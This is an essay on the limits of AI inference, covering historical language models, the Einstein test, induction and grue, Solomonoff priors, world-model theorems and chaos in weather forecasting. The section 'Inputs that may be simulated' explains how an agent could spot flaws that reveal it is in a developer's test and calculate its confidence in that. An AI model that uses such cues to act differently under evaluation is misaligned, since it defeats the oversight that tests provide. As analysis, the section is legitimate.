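A real system might well think of general relativity. As Yudkowsky notes, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and a system that explored enough mathematics could write down Einstein's equations too. But deducing the theory requires evidence that favours it over its rivals, and titotal is right that three frames of video don't contain that evidence.

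Still, considering a theory early can save a lot of time, because a system can use it to decide what to measure. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newtonian predictions, and they attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet. A system that was already considering relativity could have asked for the same observations and recognised them as evidence for it. Yudkowsky's wider point, that people learn much less from their data than they could, doesn't depend on the apple example.

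### The Einstein test

Developers can give an AI system everything people have written, so it doesn't have to start from three frames of video. A more realistic test would be to give a system only what scientists knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

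*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, sets out a formal test in which the developers first hand over an AI system's design and training methods. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and supplies the knowledge available before it. Because the developers don't choose the breakthrough, they can't easily design the system around the answer.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would be much cheaper, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on a question only indirectly. A model could avoid mentioning Einstein and still be biased towards ideas that later turned out well.

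*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment meant to measure the effect of such knowledge. A model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, read about five pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one in each pair that reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science, such as Einstein's theory and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but 48% of the time when the researchers replaced them with meaningless ones. Guessing would have scored 50%.

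The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the answers, not judging the explanations. But accuracy also fell on the invented pairs, from 83% to 25%, although the model couldn't have remembered how those turned out. It also always chose correctly on the Einstein and Lorentz pair, even when it was disguised. Ordinary names may help a model reason as well as remember, and each pair had only 12 trials in each condition.

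### Models trained on old text

Developers train a historical model only on text written before a chosen date, so there is no need to pretend that later discoveries are unknown. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built one called GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (pieces of text) from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in Nature, describes how Hla tested it. He gave the model descriptions of effects that physicists could already observe, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity.

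The model failed most of the time, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light arrives in packets of energy, but it leaves out the crucial claim that each packet's energy depends on the light's frequency. The idea of light as particles also goes back to Newton, so the model could have picked up a similar idea from its training text. Hla used a modern language model as a judge, and a judge that already knows the right answer may be too generous to a vague one. The lift was also a large hint, because thinking of it was one of Einstein's main achievements.

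Two larger historical models followed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913.

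Both teams measured their models' surprise at text about later events. Surprise is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability. Researchers calculate it by converting the probability to bits and dividing by the text's length. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2 to the power −120, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured this on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise in historical models around the models' cutoff dates, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat.

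These results show that the cutoffs mostly work. They are weaker evidence of whether a model can predict later events, because descriptions of those events may contain unfamiliar names and words. For example, a model could have predicted another great war and still assign a low probability to the word "Hiroshima".

Talkie also took a programming test, although its training text predates digital computers. After seeing some example programs in Python, it managed a few very simple tasks. In one, it was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that it understood inverse functions. The inference is small, but the model can't have copied it from Python programs in its training text, because there were none.

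### How later text gets in

Historical language models, which are meant to learn only from text written before a cutoff date, often learn about later events. This can happen when modern documents carry the wrong date or old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both facts to publications that began before 1913 and continued for decades, which a library had catalogued under their starting dates.

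Further training can also introduce modern ideas. The developers of Talkie used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers, and GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on answers that modern models had written. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting each training answer to words from the historical source and a short list of common words.

They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events. In the table, the lower figure counts answers that gave the right year and some correct information beyond the question. The higher figure doesn't require the year.

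| Model | Text up to | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% to 13.5% | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence against leakage, because these models also fail to recall most of what happened before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM recalled at most 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, information about roughly 3% of the later events got into its training text. This estimate rests on a handful of answers, and it is probably too low, because a leaked event is likely to appear in fewer documents than an earlier one, which makes it harder to recall. Even a little leakage matters for the Einstein test, since a single page about curved spacetime could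 reveal the answer.

### What small models can't show

GPT-1900's failure to invent relativity is very weak evidence about what larger systems could do. A model that can recall so few well-known events probably handles nineteenth-century physics poorly too. If such a model would fail 999 times out of 1,000 whether or not a much larger one could succeed, its failure hardly changes the odds that the larger one could.

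Making historical models bigger may not solve this, because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022 but far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. Text quality is also a problem. They found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

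In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) also suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Nobody has written about the laws of an invented world, so they can't leak into the training data, and researchers can generate as much data as they like. Zhang describes a test of this kind by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who gave an AI model the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. All the planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but the model came up with a different, wrong law for each system. The test shows that a model can learn from orbits without finding the law behind them, but not what a general-purpose system would do if asked to look for a law and allowed to check its ideas.

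### Zahavy's argument about new premises

In *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that more text and computing power wouldn't be enough. He distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose a bakery stamps a star on all its loaves. Someone who knows this and buys a loaf there can deduce that it will have a star. Someone who has bought many loaves there, all with stars, can infer by induction that the bakery stamps every loaf. Someone who finds a loaf with a star can guess that it came from that bakery, which is abduction, or inference to an explanation.

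His argument about general relativity runs roughly as follows:

1. Einstein couldn't have reached his premises by induction, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data and astronomers thought that a hidden planet explained Mercury.
2. He couldn't have deduced them, because premises are what a deduction starts from.
3. He therefore reached them by abduction. He imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space, noticed that objects in it would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent.
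4. This step relied on a physical simulation in his mind, based on what falling and acceleration feel like.
5. Language models have only text, so they can't take it.

Zahavy grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive relativity from Einstein's premises. It might even have been quicker than Einstein. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such a mistake by trying different combinations of assumptions.

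The first step is weaker than it looks, because an AI system could have a reason to look for a new theory even if the predictions of Newton's theory contained almost no errors. The theory clashed with the physics of light and electromagnetism, and Zahavy accepts that a system could notice the clash. He replies that noticing a contradiction is different from choosing the premises that resolve it. He also thinks that a system looking for simple theories would have kept Newton's theory and added a hidden planet, because the route to relativity became more complicated before it became simpler. This is a fair objection to a system that makes only small improvements, but not to one that can explore a complicated idea for a while before judging it.

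The fourth and fifth steps depend on Einstein's account of how his own mind worked. His use of an imagined sensation doesn't show that everyone needs one. All objects fall at the same rate, which is a clue to the equivalence of acceleration and gravity that requires no sensation. Even titotal's two apples show this, and his remark that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship is very close to Einstein's thought. Many leading systems now learn from images too, and some can run simulations, so a limit on text-only models may not apply to them. Zahavy himself expects that simulated worlds in which a system can act will remove the obstacle.

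### The discoveries of 2026

Zahavy's claim is hard to defend if it means that AI systems can't produce new explanations. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites laboratory-confirmed hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist as a reason the limit remains open to debate. But the system's explanation of how DNA spreads between bacteria isn't a new basic premise, because most of its parts had already been published.

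AI systems have recently settled famous problems in mathematics, which raises the same question. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points by combining techniques from two fields. According to Zhang, Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions but drew on ideas already in the literature.

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

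| Type of discovery | Example by people | Example by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New prediction or application | Transistors | Protein folding, weather forecasts |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None by July 2026 |

The empty place in the table supports a narrower version of Zahavy's claim, that AI has not yet given physics a new founding principle. Shalyt and colleagues think the reason is the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work, rather than a lack of creativity, because new ideas are easy to come up with. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most people find plausible, whereas a revolutionary theory tends to look wrong at first.

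This is a believable account of why such discoveries are hard for language models, but the lack of such discoveries so far proves little. Suppose all the world's physicists together produce one new founding principle every 20 years on average. An AI system as good at this as all of them combined would still have about a 90% chance of producing none in its first two years. Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that no simple and testable theory remains to be found, though they think it is too early to conclude this.

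### What an experiment adds

Protein design is a good example of how far inference can go before an experiment is needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that its general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, each meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

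A random protein would almost never bind to a chosen target, so an 11% success rate shows that a great deal could be worked out with the models in advance. But about eight designs in nine failed, and it took laboratory tests to identify which ones.

The value of those tests can be measured in bits. Suppose that a system gives each of 100 designs an 11% chance of binding and can't distinguish between them. A success then provides about 3.2 bits and a failure about 0.17, because a success was less likely. The average is 0.5 bits per test, or 50 bits for the batch. If the system had already extracted everything relevant from the information it had, further thought couldn't supply those bits. A real system probably hasn't, so a better one might reach a higher success rate with the same information, before any testing.

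A capable system can also get more from each test by choosing it well. A yes-or-no result gives the most information, one bit, when the system thinks both outcomes are equally likely. To learn how binding works, it should therefore test some designs it is quite unsure about, but if the goal is only to find a protein that binds, it should test the designs it thinks most likely to succeed.

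## Choosing between theories that fit the same evidence

The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the one before, and with 14 if the nth number is n² − n + 2. A fourth number would rule out at least one of these rules, but infinitely many others would still fit. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible theories. A superintelligence could list far more of the rules than a person could, but listing more of them wouldn't help it decide which one to believe.

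### Hume's problem and "grue"

David Hume asked what justifies expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow on the grounds that it always has so far. The inference assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, since bread could become poisonous overnight without contradiction. It would be circular to argue from experience that the assumption will hold because it has held so far, since that argument relies on the same assumption.

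Greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. A superintelligence might deduce from the chemistry of digestion that tomorrow's bread will nourish people, but the deduction depends on the laws of chemistry holding tomorrow, and all its evidence for those laws comes from the past. Hume thought that people form such expectations by habit and can't help it. A reliabilist would add that such beliefs, including an AI system's, are justified if the world is in fact regular enough for induction to work, even if nobody can prove to a sceptic that it is.

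Even someone who grants that the future will resemble the past has to say in which respects. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first dug up in 2050 will be blue.

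Whether the definition of a colour word contains a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. People who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's answer was to prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions. An AI system trained on human text inherits that preference, which explains why it will predict green emeralds but does not justify the prediction.

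It is also unsafe to reject every theory that says a pattern changes at some point. Water contracts as it cools to 4°C, then expands as it cools further. Someone whose readings all came from above 4°C would wrongly expect it to keep contracting.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hume's problem is related to a set of mathematical results in machine learning called the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 8 possible histories (2³). There are 128 possible prediction rules (2⁷), because a rule needs a guess for each of the seven records she might have: one blank record, two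 after one day, and four after two days.

Of the eight possible histories, the rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in each of three, two mistakes in each of another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every other rule has the same distribution of mistakes, but over different histories. This is because a rule and a pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, hit, miss, together determine what the first bowl was like, then the second, then the third. For any rule, each of the eight patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history. If all the histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including one that expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

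According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, people who conclude that all learning methods are equally good are treating all histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, each bowl is an independent coin toss, so even after 99 tasty bowls the chance of another is still 50%. The theorems give no reason to think that our world is like that.

Mathematicians have proved that no method working from data alone succeeds in every possible world. Each method has an inductive bias, a tendency to extend the data in some ways rather than others, and it does well where that bias suits the world. In many standard methods, the user supplies the bias openly, as a set of candidate theories. For suitable sets and with enough data, mathematicians can then prove that the candidate with the fewest errors so far will do nearly as well as the best one. *Statistical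 learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) emphasises that this justifies the method only relative to the set. No set has an absolute justification. A superintelligence could have a much better bias than people do, perhaps because it had learned which biases work, but its way of learning that would have a bias too.

### Whether simplicity is the answer

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, and Solomonoff's prior makes this precise by assigning higher probability to shorter programs. But a program's length depends on the programming language (usually called the reference machine). In a language with a short word for "grue" and none for "green", "all emeralds are grue" is a simpler theory than "all emeralds are green".

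A standard result limits this dependence. Suppose a 1,000-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs. If the second machine can express something in L bits, the first can express it in at most L + 1,000 bits, and the extra 1,000 doesn't grow as data arrives. For a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the machine also changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

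A thousand extra mistakes matter little to a system that predicts billions of bits, but a system with only 20 readings might be wrong about all of them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some machine makes that continuation the most probable. It proposes putting existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the new data, so that the sequence is no longer short. Pre-training does something similar for a language model. The earlier knowledge helps when it bears on the question, but it can't separate two theories that agree about everything anyone has recorded, as the green and grue theories do.

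The word "constant" can also mislead. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for two fixed machines, the difference per bit shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but for fixed data, the difference can be made as large as one likes by choosing different machines. He also doubts that Solomonoff's method supports simplicity as a guide to truth. The method eventually learns any computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some probability. A prior that favoured a few very complicated hypotheses would also learn these patterns, provided it left out no computable hypothesis.

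### Priors that experience never corrects

A system that only predicts can recover from a bad prior because data keeps arriving whatever it does, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the data it needs. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an ideal agent that extends Solomonoff's method to choosing actions and always takes the one with the highest expected reward. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" for it, which gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some routine but gives it no more reward once it deviates.

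Suppose the agent is 99% confident that it is in such a world. As long as it follows the routine, it sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world, so under Bayes' rule its confidence stays at 99%. Breaking the routine would show which kind of world it is in, but the agent expects disaster if it does, so it never tries unless it expects almost no reward from the routine. It can therefore keep following a bad routine, such as one that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

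In this example, the machine behind the prior needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, so it isn't obviously strange. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Making the agent explore more would help, but it could lead the agent into situations it can't get out of.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam argued that a perfect learning machine is impossible. Such a machine would have to learn, eventually, any pattern that a computer program can generate, and it would have to be a program itself. To defeat any program that predicts a stream of 0s and 1s:

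1. Run the program to find the probability it gives to the next bit being 1.
2. If that probability is above 50%, make the next bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Add the bit to the stream and return to step 1.

These steps are a program, so the stream is the kind of pattern the machine should learn. But the machine never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%, no matter how much of the stream it receives.

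Solomonoff's method can learn the stream because no computer can carry it out. Its defenders hoped that a weaker standard would be enough, since a computer can approximate the probabilities of whole sequences from below, getting closer with every step. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, replies that a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the ratio can't be approximated even in this way. Anyone using approximations must also stop at some point and predict. If a program decides when to stop, Putnam's argument applies to the approximation and the stopping rule together.

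*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the method either depends on an arbitrary choice of language or is uncomputable and therefore useless as a guide. "Useless" seems too strong, because an unreachable ideal may still help us compare real methods. Putnam's result also leaves room for extremely good learners, because nature has no tendency to do the opposite of what a particular machine predicts. A human opponent might, however, and could follow the three steps above with an exact copy of the AI system.

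### A model that predicted orbits without the law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the study of simulated solar systems mentioned earlier, tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

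The researchers used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To find out what lay behind this success, they used an "inductive bias probe", which looks at how a model extends a small amount of new data:

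1. Invent a task whose answers depend only on what matters in Newton's theory, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 examples of the task.
3. Record its answers for other orbits.
4. Repeat this for 100 tasks, and check whether the model treats orbits alike when their Newtonian descriptions are similar.

It mostly didn't. The researchers then trained the model to predict the force on each planet, and used a separate program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on one of the two masses, m₁, but not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

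That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the model was given only positions, apart from two force readings from each system in the test. But the researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their movements, and the formula was still wrong.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Models that almost always chose legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training on prediction had taught the models the distinctions they needed to predict moves and few others.

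Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose models from 2025 the force at 10 of 450 points on an orbit and asked for the values at the other 440, without saying that the numbers were forces. The answers were mostly poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger AI systems of late 2026.

### Changing the built-in assumptions

The transformer's failure may have come from its design rather than from any limit on learning by prediction. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed three of its built-in assumptions:

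- The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. The new one received coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- The researchers added small random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct its own mistakes instead of building on them.
- They limited how many past positions the model could use, in some versions to just two.

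With 100 past positions, the model learned a Keplerian description of the orbit. Probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. With two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

This falls short of rediscovering Newton's law. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that in Newton's theory a planet's last two positions determine the next one if the Sun's mass is known. The Sun's mass never varied in their data, whereas Vafa and colleagues had used stars of many masses. The network also never stated a law, and the researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

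The Keplerian version predicted orbits more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the errors, so anyone choosing between the two by their success on orbits would have picked Kepler's. Newton's theory is preferable because it also explains many other phenomena, but a system with data only on undisturbed orbits has no evidence about them.

### What a capable agent must have learned

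Agents that pursue goals need to know more than a system that only predicts the next position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem to this effect in *General agents contain world models*. The term "world model" covers many kinds of model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and none has to capture every detail of what it represents. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

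The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who sees how the agent acts when given various goals can then work out any of the probabilities, P, with an error of at most

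√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and an agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 8 percentage points. If it can handle only two steps, the limit is 79 points, which is too high to be useful.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, suppose a robot must press a red or blue button before trying a sticky door 100 times. It succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most 60 times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue if the door opens on more than about 60% of tries, and red if it opens less often. An examiner can repeat the offer with other numbers in place of 60 and estimate how often the door opens from where the robot switches buttons.

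Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to surroundings the agent can't fully see, and to less general agents.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the orbit experiments, because the transformer had no goals to pursue. An agent could also meet the theorem's conditions without finding any simple law, since Kepler's ellipses also predict well. The agent may know little about rare events. Its behaviour must contain the information, but it need not use that information for planning, and Richens and colleagues make no deeper claim about what it knows. No real environment fits the assumptions exactly, but the theorem gives a reason to treat success on long, unfamiliar tasks as evidence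 of a world model.

### Why observation often can't settle causes

According to Richens and colleagues, an agent could even be perfect at achieving goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds:

| | Poor sleep | Good sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 400 | 100 |
| No back pain | 100 | 400 |

On one theory, half of people have back pain, which makes 80% of them sleep badly, and 20% of the others sleep badly anyway. On another, half of people sleep badly, which gives 80% of them back pain, and 20% of the others have back pain anyway. Both theories predict the same survey results, so surveying even a million people wouldn't help to choose between them.

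People with back pain may sleep badly because the pain ruins their sleep, because poor sleep causes the pain, or because stress causes both. These theories differ on what would happen if doctors removed everyone's back pain. If the pain was ruining sleep, the share of people who sleep badly would fall from 50% to 20%. Under the other two theories, it would stay at 50%. Observation alone can sometimes narrow the choice, for example when one problem clearly starts before the other, but even then a hidden common cause may explain both.

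Two models can fit the same experimental results and still make different predictions about a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system knows exactly how two treatments affect a disease and blood pressure. Their figures imply that 40% of patients do well on treatment A and 60% on treatment B. Doctors now want to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One model that fits all the earlier results implies that 20% of these patients will do well on A and 80% on B. Another fits them equally well but implies 80% for A and 40% for B. The doctors need a new experiment to find out which is right, although Bellot and colleagues show that existing data can sometimes narrow the possible answers enough to rule out a treatment.

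A language model learns from text without intervening in anything, but some of that text describes interventions. Suppose it reads that researchers gave a painkiller to a randomly chosen half of 1,000 patients, and that those patients slept better than the rest. That report gives it causal information that the survey couldn't. The information is testimony, which is also how most people know that smoking causes cancer. It is only as good as the researchers' work, and it covers only experiments that someone chose to run and report.

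### Inputs that may be simulated

In a well-known sceptical scenario, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it the signals that a normal body would send. The brain has the same experiences it would have in a body out in the world, so it seems to have no evidence that it isn't in a vat.

AI systems routinely encounter evidence that fits more than one theory. Developers test agents in simulated offices with invented companies and customers, so a refund request that an agent reads may come from a person or from a script.

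If a simulation were perfect, every input would be equally likely in a test and in the real world, so no input could move the agent's credence that it is being tested away from its prior. The agent may have learned from its training text that developers run many tests, so it can reasonably start with a substantial prior, whereas people have no reason to think that brains in vats are common.

Tests are rarely perfect. The computer's clock may disagree with the dates in the documents, or a website may return the same page whatever the agent requests. Suppose that 30% of tests contain such a flaw, that 1% of real tasks contain something similar, and that the agent starts out 50% confident that it is in a test. Finding such a flaw should raise its confidence to about 97%, but finding none should lower it only to about 41%.

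Good evidence that an agent is in the real world and not a test would have to be hard for testers to fake, such as a message with a bank's valid digital signature. Even this is limited, because testers can feed genuine messages into a test. The signature shows that the message came from the bank, but not that a refund will reach anyone. A test may also match the real world exactly until the agent does something unusual. As with the dogmatic prior, an agent that never does so will gain no evidence either way.

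Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat couldn't think that it was in one, because its word "vat" wouldn't refer to real vats. This argument does little to rule out that a language model's present task is a test, because the model learned its words from people in the ordinary world and can use them to raise that possibility meaningfully.

Under the safety condition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. This suggests that if tests are common, the agent may not know that a real customer is waiting, even when one is, because it could easily have been dealing with a script. But it can still know that the message asks for a refund and that the amounts in it add up, because both could be just as true in a test.

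## What no system could know or predict

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows where everything in the universe is at a single moment and what forces act on it. If it could also do the calculations, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

An AI system inside the universe can't match that intellect. A couple might ask one whether it will rain at noon on their wedding day, a month from now. The system can't measure the air precisely enough to say, and even with perfect measurements it might not finish the calculation before the wedding. Better instruments and faster computers might help with that question. But suppose the bride's brother asks whether he will attend, having decided to do the opposite of whatever the system tells him. Both "yes" and "no" will then be wrong, however good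 the system's instruments and computers are.

### How small errors grow

Quantum mechanics rules out the measurements Laplace's intellect would need, because a particle's position and momentum can't both be known exactly. Often this doesn't matter. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without knowing where each of the Moon's atoms is. It matters much more in chaotic systems, such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially:

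error after t days = starting error × 2^(t ÷ T)

T is the time an error takes to double. Suppose that T is 1.5 days, that thermometers are off by 0.1°C, and that a forecast becomes useless once it is off by 3.2°C. The error needs five doublings to get that far, so the forecast lasts 7.5 days. Thermometers 1,000 times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, and so would add about 15 days. A forecast lasting 60 days would need thermometers about 34 billion times more precise than the originals. (The formula holds only while errors are small. They stop growing once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a randomly chosen day would be.)

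Errors grow even faster in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million and is as large as a bumper.

### The argument that chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts a ceiling on some abilities however intelligent a system is. Their essay, for the research group AI Impacts, reasons roughly as follows:

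1. Every measurement and every model contains some error, and physics guarantees at least a tiny one.
2. In a chaotic system, that error grows until it is as large as whatever someone wanted to predict.
3. No amount of intelligence can then recover the lost information.
4. Extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail.

Their main example is the weather. They state that after about ten days, simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages for the same place do. They also think chaos may affect people, since single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. They say it is still at least partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale errors into different behaviour.

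### How far ahead weather can be predicted

The ten-day figure is too low as a general limit. Meteorologists have long put the limit for a single forecast at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites earlier research that found that averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting points gives some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

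Their reason is more pessimistic than the formula above, which allows a forecast of any length if the measurements are good enough. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, may grow much faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that measuring features half the size adds seven days to a forecast, halving the size again adds 3.5 days, and so on. The total gain would never exceed 14 days, however fine the measurements.

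Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with the AI weather model introduced in *GraphCast* (2022). The model learned from past weather records and makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times. On average, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

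Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. They claim only that starting conditions exist from which a month's weather can be predicted.

Even that depends on whether the adjustments brought the starting conditions closer to the real atmosphere or compensated for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So at least part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

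A follow-up makes the claim look weaker. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit each ten-day period. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting only the starting conditions. Similar improvements could therefore come from correcting either one, which is a case of underdetermination. Correcting the model separately for each day reduced the error by 87%, but that much freedom makes it easier to fit one stretch of weather without finding a correction that works more generally. They conclude that their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result is less certain.

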